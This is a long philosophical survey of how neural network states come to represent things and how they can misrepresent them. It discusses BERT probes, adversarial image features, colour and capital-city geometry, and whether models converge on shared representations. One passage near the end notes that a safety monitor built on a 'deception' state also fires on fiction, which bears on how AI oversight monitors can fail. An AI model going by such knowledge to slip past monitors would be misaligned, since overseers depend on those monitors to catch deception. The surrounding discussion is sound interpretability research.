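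They also deny that cameras or a robot body would solve the problem. They imagine a network that learns to predict complete recordings of people's sights, sounds and movements. It would connect the word "coconut" with how coconuts look and feel, but its task would still be to predict recordings. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to turn an instruction, such as to clean up a spilt drink, into steps. Nobody trained the language model on whether the steps worked, so being attached to a robot gave its states no new functions. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer robot models whose training links perception and action to success. They think this training can select states for helping the robot bring about the right result.

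By this standard, the octopus is limited more by its lack of feedback than by never having encountered a coconut. If the islander followed its advice about coconuts and reported what happened, and the octopus changed its later advice accordingly, some of its states could acquire the function of tracking coconuts. Bender and Koller may well be right about an octopus that only predicts the next signal, but their conclusion wouldn't automatically extend to a model trained on whether its answers are true.

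Williams concludes that learning only from text doesn't in principle prevent a model from representing the world, but that researchers still have to find out whether any given model does, and for which parts of the world. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because models have such unusual training histories, their states may have contents that match no human concept. The content of a state might then be neither "the capital of Poland" nor "what people write about the capital of Poland".

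### The same weights without the history

All these theories make content depend on the past, which leads to a well-known objection. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a human. The duplicate, Swampman, would behave just like the original but would have no evolutionary history and would have learned nothing. A strict teleosemantic theory therefore implies that its brain states are about nothing, which many people find hard to accept.

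We can put the objection in terms of a network. Suppose someone fills a file with random bits, and they happen to match the weights of a trained language model exactly. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion, but it is possible. The random network would answer "Warsaw" whenever the trained one did, and every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. Yet no selection gave its states any function, so by the historical theories they represent nothing. (Copying a trained model's weights to another computer is different, because people copy them for the abilities that training produced.)

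A less extreme case is two networks with identical weights but different training histories. One was trained only on prediction, and the other was trained on prediction and then on feedback for truth. After the move to Kraków, "Warsaw" is an error for only one of them, even though the networks are internally identical.

If representations are meant to explain behaviour, this looks like a serious problem, since identical behaviour with identical causes ought to have the same explanation. Part of the answer is that history explains why the network has weights that work so well, rather than how those weights produce its behaviour. For the random network, the only explanation is luck. History also provides the standard for error. A stain on a wall might look exactly like an old map of Toronto, but it isn't an out-of-date map, because it was never supposed to match the streets. Similarly, the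 random network's "Warsaw" doesn't match the facts, but without some history or purpose, that mismatch isn't yet the network's failure.

Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled representations at first. As Landau and Keren explain, he adds that it would soon acquire them by interacting with its surroundings and learning what worked. This reply is harder to apply to a network whose weights stay fixed once people start using it, because it can't learn from feedback in the ordinary way. Another of Shea's processes, contribution to persistence, might still apply. If people kept the random network running because its answers were true, and would have deleted it otherwise, true answers would be contributing to its persistence. The network could then acquire the task of answering truthfully even though its weights never changed.

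If content depends on history, researchers cannot determine it from the weights and activations alone, however complete their analysis. They also need to know what data the model was trained on and what feedback it received, which companies often keep secret. Someone who rejects the historical theories avoids this problem but has to find another way to explain why the content is "fly" rather than "fly or bee".

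### Skills picked up from a prompt

Language models can also pick up a skill from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their computer colour codes, such as "red" with [255; 0; 0]. The model then did well at producing codes for colour words that weren't among the examples. Its earlier training hadn't selected the states it used for exactly this task, so it isn't obvious that those states have the function of representing colours.

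Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is real but temporary learning. They cite evidence that processing a set of examples can have the same effect as making small adjustments to the weights. The examples also set a standard by which a code can be wrong for a given colour. They conclude that the model can acquire a function that concerns the world, if only for as long as the prompt lasts.

Reading examples probably does not amount to selection. In training, the model produces an output, receives feedback, and changes. In a prompt, it usually receives other people's correct answers and then responds once, so its states have not been stabilised by their success. On Millikan's theory, those states could still get functions from the mechanism that produces them. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern still has the function of matching the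 background, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing matches. Pre-training could similarly have selected a general mechanism for picking up tasks from examples, and the states this mechanism produces would inherit their functions from it.

In a purely pre-trained model, though, what they inherit may not concern colours. Suppose the prompt pairs "red" with the code for blue, "blue" with the code for green and "green" with the code for red, and then repeats "red". If the mechanism's function is to continue patterns, the model succeeds by giving the code for blue again, even though that is the wrong code for red. As with "Warsaw", whether the model has made a mistake depends on whether its training selected for true answers or only for probable ones.

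## Testing whether the state can be wrong

BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and the proposed explanation is that one of its states wrongly marked "waltzes" as a verb. Even if a researcher has found a state that seems to be about parts of speech, the mistake could have arisen in several ways:

- *A false state.* The state marks "waltzes" as a verb, and later layers act on that.
- *No information.* The state carries no information about part of speech, so it can't be right or wrong about it.
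- *Misuse.* The state correctly marks "waltzes" as a noun, but later layers handle this information badly.
- *A different content.* The state is about the ending "-es", which "waltzes" does have, so the state is right and the researcher misidentified its content.

Misrepresentation explains an error only if the state itself is false, not if the system misused it. Baker and colleagues illustrate misuse with a person wearing image-flipping glasses, who has usable information about where an object is but reaches the wrong way. They count misuse as another kind of misrepresentation, but it seems better to keep the two apart, because repairing a misused state means changing a different part of the system than repairing a false one.

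### Correcting the state

Harding tests for a false state by correcting it. Let *p* be the true answer about some property of the input, for instance that "waltzes" is certainly a noun. An intervention *a* on the activation *h* has to bring every successful and plausible probe *g* closer to that answer:

D(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < D(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*)),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The intervention also has to leave the probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the network then does better at its task, the activation misrepresented the property.

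Researchers can approximate such a correction by gradient descent, which changes the activation in small steps that each lower the probe's loss. In an invented example, a linear probe chooses between noun and verb. It gives the activation *h* a score, **θ**·*h* + *b*, and converts the score into a probability *P* that the word is a noun. Each step adds α(1 − *P*)**θ** to the activation, where α sets the size of the steps. If **θ** is (3, 4) and α is 0.1, a step raises the score by 2.5(1 − *P*). For "waltzes", *P* starts at 6 per cent, and three steps take it to 40, 75 and 85 per cent. Because only "noun" is correct, the divergence is −log₂ *P*, and it falls from 4.06 to 0.23 bits.

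| Invented example | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: "waltzes" is a noun | 6 | 85 |
| Probe: "danced" is a verb | 97 | 96 |
| Probe: "John" is the subject | 95 | 95 |
| BERT: the sentence is grammatical | 30 | 81 |

The two middle rows check whether the change aimed at "waltzes" also affected what BERT has computed about "danced". If it had, we couldn't tell which change made BERT accept the sentence. Here the other probes' outputs hardly change and BERT now accepts the sentence, so the activation meets the test for misrepresentation.

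Harding's definition requires only that the output improve. If the probability of "grammatical" had risen from 30 to 35 per cent, the state would still count as misrepresenting "waltzes", but the misrepresentation would explain very little of the error. The size of the improvement is therefore worth reporting too.

A failed correction is as hard to interpret as a failed erasure. Harding notes that current gradient methods rely on a single probe, so they might change that probe's output without changing the information that later layers use.

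We want to know what BERT would have done if it had represented "waltzes" correctly. Harding points out that copying in the activation for a noun from a sentence that BERT handles well, which might seem simpler, instead shows what BERT does with a state that belongs to another case.

### Improvement without a false state

Harding's test can mistake a lack of information for misrepresentation, because supplying the right answer can improve the model's output in either case. Suppose the state distinguishes nouns from verbs for most words, but for "waltzes" the probe gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Pushing the state towards "noun" could still make BERT accept a sentence that uses "waltzes" as a noun. The definition would count this as misrepresentation, although the state hadn't favoured "verb".

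Harding's information criterion excludes a pattern of activations that carries no information about part of speech for any word. It doesn't exclude a single uninformative activation within an informative pattern. One further check is to look at the probe's verdict before the correction. Another is to erase the information instead of correcting it. If BERT was acting on "verb", erasing that should already help, so the probability of "grammatical" might go from 30 to 45 per cent after erasure and to 81 per cent after correction. If the state was uninformative, the probability might start at 45 per cent, stay there after erasure and rise only after correction. (These figures are invented too.)

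When later layers misuse a state, it can also look like misrepresentation. Suppose the probe already gives "noun" 95 per cent, and an intervention that raises this to 99 per cent improves the output. It would be odd to call the original state false, since the stronger signal may make up for later layers that give it too little weight. The researcher should probe those layers to find where the information about "waltzes" gets lost or reversed.

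Correcting the state can't show whether it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb or correctly represents the ending "-es". If the later layers treat that ending as a sign of a verb, pushing the state away from "-es" will make BERT accept the sentence, just as correcting a false "verb" would. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to test other words. If the state is wrong about "waltzes" but right about "boxes" and "dishes", it probably misrepresents the part of speech of "waltzes". If it treats every noun in "-es" as it treats verbs, and also misses verbs without that ending, it is tracking the ending. Under some theories, as the last section explained, such a state would still be about verbs because of how the later layers use it.

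### Two errors that cancel

The opposite problem arises when a network is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose BERT accepts a sentence roughly when it finds exactly one main verb, but it classifies the noun "waltzes" as a verb and the verb "danced" as a noun. It still finds one verb, so it correctly accepts the sentence, with a probability of, say, 80 per cent.

Correcting only the state for "waltzes" leaves the sentence with no verb, and the probability falls to 25 per cent. Correcting only the state for "danced" leaves it with two verbs, and the probability falls to 30 per cent. Neither correction improves the output, so by Harding's definition neither state misrepresents anything, though both are false. The test can avoid this mistake by also correcting both states together. If the probability then returns to 85 per cent, both states were false, and each kept the correction of the other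 from improving the output.

Nobody can test every combination of states in a large network, so the researcher needs some idea of where the second error is. Looking for the same false state in other sentences also helps. If BERT wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence but represents the other words correctly, correcting that one state should improve the output.

### An error or an exception

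Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, so a network that never makes a mistake can still represent things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts this requirement and explains it intuitively as meaning that researchers can causally intervene on representations. This looks too weak, because a researcher can intervene on any activation, but the new value is an error only if something makes it wrong.

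In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) examine where that standard could come from. They treat an explanation of a network as a simpler algorithm that abstracts from it. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part or aspect of the network's state, and changing that part or aspect has the same effects as changing the variable. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. In the natural algorithm, one variable records whether the shapes match, another whether the facial expressions match, and a third whether the first two agree.

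Suppose a network follows this algorithm except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state that normally goes with matching faces, so it gives the wrong answer. If we describe the network with the original algorithm, it misrepresents these faces as matching. But a second algorithm, in which the variable means "the faces match, or they are this particular pair", fits the network perfectly, and its variable is never wrong. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second algorithm and not the first. Geiger and colleagues conclude that, for states in the middle of a network, misrepresentation seems to depend on our being entitled to prefer a less accurate account of what the network does.

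They suggest two possible reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. A larger system might treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. The simpler algorithm might also better predict what happens in new cases. If the child compares things in general, she should still succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. If she fails, her state at best represents sameness within some limited domain.

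This is the disjunction problem again, and prediction helps with it. "Verb, or the word 'waltzes'" is a poor description of BERT's state because the exception doesn't help predict the state for any other word. But "ends in '-es'" is as simple as "verb", so we can't choose between those two descriptions by their simplicity.

### Adversarial images

The most studied errors of this kind come from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, tiny changes to the pixels in a photograph of a dog might make a classifier label it "cat". One might interpret this as the network having a false state whose content is that there is a cat.

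Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero, so that it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. Training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. Some useful features may be patterns that people can't see and an adversary can easily reverse.

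To test this, they altered each training image so that a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen class, then changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version, they chose the new class at random, and in the other it depended on the original class, so that every dog picture might be labelled "cat".

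| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new class set by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The last row gives the clearest evidence, because a classifier that had learned from those pictures that things shaped like dogs are cats would get ordinary dogs wrong. To do well, it had to learn from the invisible alterations, and these had to resemble patterns that go with cats in unaltered photographs. The result with randomly chosen classes is less clear, because a little information about visible features can leak into the new labels.

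There are therefore at least two ways to describe the network's state when it labels the altered dog "cat". The state could be about cats and false, or about a pattern that usually accompanies cats and correct, since that pattern is present. In the second case, the mistake is treating the pattern as enough for the label. Harding's correction wouldn't distinguish the two, since pushing the state towards "dog" should improve the answer either way.

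The theories of content from the last section divide here much as they did over the frog. On Neander's view, the state is about what the early layers can detect, which would be the pattern. On Millikan's or Shea's, it matters why responding to the pattern was useful in training. It helped the classifier match labels that people had given to pictures of cats, which favours "cat" as the content and makes the state wrong. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon, since features invisible to people can matter as much in standard training as visible ones. That is a fair account of why networks learn the invisible features, but it doesn't follow that the network was right about the dog, because people also supplied the labels.

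The more charitable description doesn't fit every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed examples that exploit no useful feature, and from which a new classifier can't learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. In these cases the state hasn't detected a pattern that goes with cats, so if it represents anything relevant, it is wrong. Training a new classifier on the altered images can tell the two kinds apart, but it needs a whole set of images and can't show which kind a single image is.

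The invisible patterns may also be less alien than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of the features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, altering a picture without whiskers might make a state respond as if whiskers were there. The state would then be false after all, but about whiskers rather than cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful enough to be called features. If they were as useful as natural ones, it argues, we would expect a network to learn good representations from them alone. High accuracy on one labelling task may be too narrow a test of usefulness.

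### Seeing faces in electrical outlets

Seeing a face in an electrical outlet is a similar mistake if the state's job is to help find other people. Baker and colleagues ask us to suppose that the fusiform face area responds to face-like objects exactly as it does to faces, although the study that supplied their pictures did find differences. If we consider only information, the response then means "a face or something face-like" and is correct for the outlet. It would also be correct if a designer were searching for objects that look like faces.

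The assumed decoder also matters. Suppose, to simplify, that the area's response is a single number. Faces produce values between 4 and 6. Most face-like objects produce values between 1 and 3, but a few produce 8 or 9. A decoder that reports a face whenever the value is above 3.5 will be wrong about those few objects. A decoder that reports a face only when the value is between 3.5 and 7 will make no mistakes. The responses are the same in both cases, so whether they count as misrepresenting the objects depends on which decoder we assume the brain has.

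Interventions can reduce this freedom. If raising the response from 5 to 9 leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, the later stages probably have no upper limit, and a response of 9 acts as a sign of a face. No such experiment can determine whether the area is for finding people or for finding face-like things. Answering that question requires something like the theories of function in the last section.

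### Is misrepresentation a barrier to interpretability?

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between John and Steve, argues that most interpretability research ignores this problem. John imagines a network with a vector for horses that sometimes becomes active for a cow at night. A researcher looking for a vector that is active only for horses won't recognise this one as the horse vector. It will look polysemantic, as if it stood for several unrelated things, when it really stands for horses and is sometimes wrong.

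They suggest a teleosemantic remedy. Training may have optimised the vector to be active when horses are present, and the vector could then have that function even if the optimisation was imperfect. Researchers would therefore have to study both what training selected for and what the trained network does. John doesn't commit himself to this theory, but values it for at least addressing error.

The diagnosis is right about methods that rely only on correlation. If someone labels a vector "horses" after looking at the inputs that activate it, and a cow also activates it, they have no principled way to tell whether the vector is mistaken or its meaning includes some cows. The diagnosis is less fair to methods that intervene, because these can show how later layers treat the vector when a cow activates it.

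One reader of the dialogue proposes judging the state by the predictions it leads to. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when someone turns on a light, and a cow appears, the observer was wrong. If the observer expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the state may mean "a horse or a cow at night". *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) also makes refutation central, and treats mental representations as falsifiable memory patterns. For a language model, a researcher could supply a story about a cow in a dark field and check whether activating the horse vector makes the model continue with neighing and saddles. This would be a good test of how the model uses the vector, but we would still need a theory of content to determine whether the model's predictions are about animals or about text.

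Another reader points out that past selection can't exclude cows at night if no ancestor ever met one. The reader suggests counting the response as a malfunction if future selection would remove it. This is easier to try on a network than on an animal, since a researcher can continue training with the difficult cases included. But the outcome depends on the labels the researcher supplies, and further training could give the vector a new content rather than reveal the old one.

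The most serious objection to the teleosemantic remedy is that training selects whole networks. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if its parts responded to odd mixtures, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, as long as it had enough of these parts in the right combination. A part that responded to a submarine would not necessarily be making a mistake. Training does adjust each weight according to its effect on the loss, but this only pushes the parts to contribute to the whole network's performance. To claim that a vector had the function of detecting horses, a researcher would need evidence that it helped during training because horses were present, and that later layers weren't already compensating for its responses to cows.

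The researcher may also have found the wrong vector. If a sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature is active for raccoons, the fault may lie in the autoencoder and not in how the network detects cats. Intervening along the feature's direction would give some evidence on this, especially if a different method of finding the direction gave the same result.

Whether a vector means "horse" and is sometimes wrong, or means "horse or cow at night", can change what we expect on new inputs. If the vector stands for horses and the darkness caused the error, a clearer picture of the same cow should turn it off. A further reply to John and Steve is that this distinction doesn't matter to safety researchers, who mainly need to know what a model will do. That is correct for inputs like those already tested, but not for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a state labelled "deception" is also active for fiction. A monitor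 built on it can allow for the known false alarms, but to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar text, the developer needs to know whether those alarms are errors about deception or correct responses to something broader.

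## Judging claims that rest on similarity of structure

Some claims concern the relations among many states, unlike the claims about BERT and "waltzes", which concern one state and one property. For example, a researcher might find that a language model's state for "red" is closer to its state for "orange" than to its state for "green". The researcher might then notice that the colours themselves are related in the same way and conclude that the model represents how colours are related.

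A map represents a place by sharing its structure, which philosophers call structural representation. The station dots on a map of Toronto are arranged as the stations are, so people can use the map to plan trips even though a dot looks nothing like a station. Philosophers' favourite biological example is the rat's place cells, hippocampal neurons that are each active mainly when the animal is in one particular place. Williams explains that cells for neighbouring places have strongly excitatory connections, so they tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the brain can run this network while the animal stays put and use the connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

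### A mapping that preserves relations

Suppose a corridor has a nest at one end, water in the middle and food at the other end. The nest is next to the water and the water is next to the food, but the nest isn't next to the food. A rat has three place cells. Cell 1 has a strong connection to cell 2, and cell 2 to cell 3, but cells 1 and 3 have none. If we assign cell 1 to the nest, cell 2 to the water and cell 3 to the food, then for any two cells *a* and *b*,

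*a* and *b* have a strong connection if and only if *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) are neighbours,

where *f*(*a*) is the place we assigned to cell *a*. An assignment like this preserves relations, and a structural correspondence is a match of this kind. The two relations can be completely different, as connection strength and spatial nearness are here.

There are six ways to assign three cells to three places, and four of them fail. For example, if cell 1 is assigned to the water, cell 2 to the nest and cell 3 to the food, the connection between cells 2 and 3 links two places that aren't neighbours. The two assignments that work both match cell 2 with the water. One matches cell 1 with the nest and cell 3 with the food, and the other swaps them. The connections alone don't favour either one. We know that cell 1 goes with the nest because it is active when the rat is there.

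A structure can also be wrong. If someone builds a wall between the water and the food, the connection between cells 2 and 3 no longer matches the corridor, and a rat that relies on it will run into the wall.

### From resemblance to exploitation

Robert Cummins helped revive this idea in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). He distinguished a representation's structure from the target the system applies it to, and treated error as a mismatch between the two. In 2004, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie stressed that the resemblance is second-order, meaning that relations among brain states mirror relations among things. Nothing in the brain has to be red or square. They also required the system to interpret the structure. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that the similarity itself has to be a cause of the system's success, so increasing or reducing it should make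 the system more or less successful. Shea's version requires the system to exploit the correspondence in performing a task function. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, describe structural accounts as the most popular current accounts of neural representation.

All of these philosophers required more than a structural match, because matches are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains. For example, we can define a relation on any three pebbles that holds between the first and second and between the second and third, but not between the first and third. The pebbles then match the rat's corridor.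 We can always find a match if we have enough items and can choose the relations freely.

Researchers who study networks have a good deal of freedom in choosing which relations among states to look for. BERT's states for ten colour words are ten points in 768 dimensions. Unless the points are arranged in a very unusual way, a linear readout can assign them any ten values we like. We could therefore find one direction that orders the colours by wavelength and another that orders them alphabetically. If we choose the relation in advance and the readout also works on new words, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

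The usual reply to Newman is that a correspondence grounds representation only if the system exploits it. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this condition into two questions.

**Is processing sensitive to the internal relation?** Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues happen to mirror some relation among things in the world. The hues don't represent that relation, because no process in the brain responds to differences in hue. For a network, an experiment has to show that the relation between activations affects processing, not just that changing single activations changes the output.

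**Does success depend on how well that relation matches the target?** Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain is sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies. But if the route-planning models are right, a rat whose place-cell connections matched the corridor less well would find the food less often.

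### Colour terms

Colour is a convenient test case because psychologists have already measured the structure of colour perception, which can be compared with the structure of a network's states. In CIELAB, a standard colour space, each colour has coordinates for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow, and the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, took the 18 terms that English speakers used most often to name 330 colour samples. They placed each term in CIELAB at the average position of the samples people had given that name. They then collected the states of BERT and two similar models for 366 simple sentences per term, like "the skirt is violet".

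They compared the two structures in two ways. First, they computed the rank correlation between the similarities of pairs of terms in the model and in CIELAB. Second, they fitted a linear map from the model's states to the CIELAB coordinates and scored it by its selectivity, which here means the share of variance it explained minus the share it explained when the coordinates were shuffled. They did the same for fastText's fixed word vectors and for simple statistics of which words occur within three words of each colour term.

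| Source of the colour vectors | Rank correlation | Selectivity of linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Neighbouring-word statistics | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A rank correlation of 0.24 is modest. Given two pairs of colours, the BERT and CIELAB orderings would match on which pair is more alike about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Still, none of the correlations remained significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. The match seems to come mainly from broad groups of colours. In both structures, the nearest neighbours of violet include purple, lavender, pink and orange, but the order within such groups didn't match consistently.

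Neither of Williams's questions has an answer here, because Abdou and colleagues didn't change the relations between the states or give the models a task that depended on colour. One could move the state for "violet" towards the one for "olive" and see whether the model starts to recommend violet for camouflage. Until someone runs a test like this, the study is evidence that a correspondence exists, but not that the models exploit it.

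### From countries to capitals

The evidence on capital cities goes further, because it includes an intervention. Word vectors support a kind of arithmetic. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the example that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" produces roughly the vector for "Rome". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for similar arithmetic inside GPT-2 Medium.

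Researchers decoded a language model's state after each layer as if that layer were the last. When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. One part of layer 19 had added a vector to the state. The researchers saved this vector and inserted it into layers 18 to 23 while the model was continuing a nonsense pattern, "table mug free China", repeated several times. The top word changed from "China" to "Beijing", although the prompt did not mention capitals.

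Across the countries that Merullo and colleagues tested, inserting the vector raised the right capital from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent of cases, it had no real effect. In those cases the top word usually remained the country, but sometimes became an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. For US states, the vector had no effect in about 20 per cent of cases, and a similar vector for turning words into upper case failed in only 4 per cent. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 had only weak associations between some rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. They also found errors caused by how the model splits names into tokens.

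Williams thinks the study hints that processing is sensitive to relations between vectors. He speculates that the model measures the step from "France" to "Paris" in the prompt's example and then takes the same step from "Poland". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the inserted vector could be a stored instruction to give the capital, which the model retrieves without measuring anything. Even then, the method works only if roughly the right step separates the states for a country and its capital, so the relation between them would still matter to the output.

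The 37 per cent could count for or against this reading, depending on whether GPT-2 can name those capitals when asked directly. If it cannot, its success correlates with having the relation, as the second question requires. If it can, it must have another way of getting from country to capital, and the vector explains less than it seems to.

### Matching the world or matching the words

Even if GPT-2 exploits the relation between its states for countries and capitals, it might be relying on which names often occur together in text, like the imaginary model that kept no record of capitals. Williams points out that its states would then match the real capitals as a side effect of matching word statistics, which reflect the world.

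Word statistics carry more of this structure than one might expect. A common measure of how strongly two words go together is their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

Suppose "ski" and "December" each occur in one passage in 100. By chance, they would occur together in one passage in 10,000. If they occur together in four, their PMI is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

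In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use this measure to explain why models arrange the months in a circle. Simple word-embedding methods learn vectors whose similarities approximate the PMI between words. In real text, the PMI of two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. When similarities depend only on this distance, the components of the similarity table are waves. The strongest two, a cosine and a sine with a period of one year, place the months in a circle. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

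They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also associated with a time of year, and those words are enough to recover the months' positions.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for places and dates. Fixed word vectors reproduce much of the evidence that researchers have found in language models. Where language models do better, the improvement is mostly in putting a person in the right century or a place in the right country, not in the finer ordering that a timeline or map would give.

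This explains where the structure comes from, but it doesn't settle what the model's states are about. Texts mention skiing in December because people ski in winter, so the statistics depend on the season, and a model whose structure matches the statistics will also match the seasons. Karkada and colleagues add that models use this geometry in their computations. We still have to find out whether the model succeeds because its states match the statistics or because they match the seasons.

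Williams proposes experiments on cases where the two matches diverge. In text, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a layer's states to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics instead, and see which change helps the model more. What counts as helping depends on the model's training, as in the case of Poland moving its capital.

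Chen and colleagues (2023) did half of this in an experiment that Williams discusses. They pushed a model's states for cities away from the values that fitted the cities' real coordinates, and the model became much worse at naming the right country. Pushing the states closer to those values helped slightly. But they didn't try the same with word statistics, so the experiment can't show which match the model relies on.

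### Do all models converge on one structure?

If a network trained only on images arrived at the same structure as one trained only on text, that structure could hardly be specific to words. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks' representations are converging as the networks become more capable, whatever kind of data they learned from, and propose that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things.

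Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images whose states in a vision model were most similar. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then measured the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

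They also explain why convergence should happen, using an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one description. Two images occur together as often as their matching descriptions do, so both pairs have the same pointwise mutual information (PMI). Any learner whose similarities equal PMI will end up with the same structure from either kind of data. They found roughly this for colours, where co-occurrence in images and in text both gave a layout close to the perceptual one. The argument doesn't strictly apply to the real world, where one picture has many possible captions. They also admit that it is hard to find an image that would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

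Three papers from 2026 disagree about how much of the evidence survives closer study. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider layers give higher scores by chance on measures that compare the whole structure, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Their remedy is to shuffle which image goes with which caption, recompute the score many times, and find the level τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

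(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. Suppose a large model scores 0.50 with a τ of 0.40, and a small one scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.16. The large model looks much better aligned, but both calibrated scores are 0.17.

Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its global similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

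Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree closely even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree on them simply because the collection contains nothing closer. When the researchers searched 15 million items instead, the fraction of the ten nearest neighbours that the models shared fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to others about the same make. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

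Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think such studies conflict partly because some test for closer agreement than others. A test that compares the ten nearest neighbours covers the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 items but only the nearest 0.00007 per cent of 15 million, so it is far stricter on the larger set. They also argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and global similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers instead.

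The claim that models share coarse structure is well supported, but the claim that they share fine structure across images and text is not. The colour terms fit this pattern, since their broad groups matched better than the order within them. Whether the models' global structures are converging is still an open question.

### Why agreement does not fix a target

Even if future models all had exactly the same internal structure, we would not know from that alone what the structure represents. For example, if two rats' place cells have the same pattern of connections, that pattern fits a corridor equally well forwards and backwards, so the match doesn't determine which end of the corridor a given cell represents. Similarity of structure is also symmetric, like mutual information, but representation is not, so similarity alone can't make one thing a representation of another.

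Landau and Keren add that agreement between models doesn't solve the disjunction problem, since the models could share an error. They think the evidence for convergence is compatible with the weaker claim that large models develop similar useful structures.

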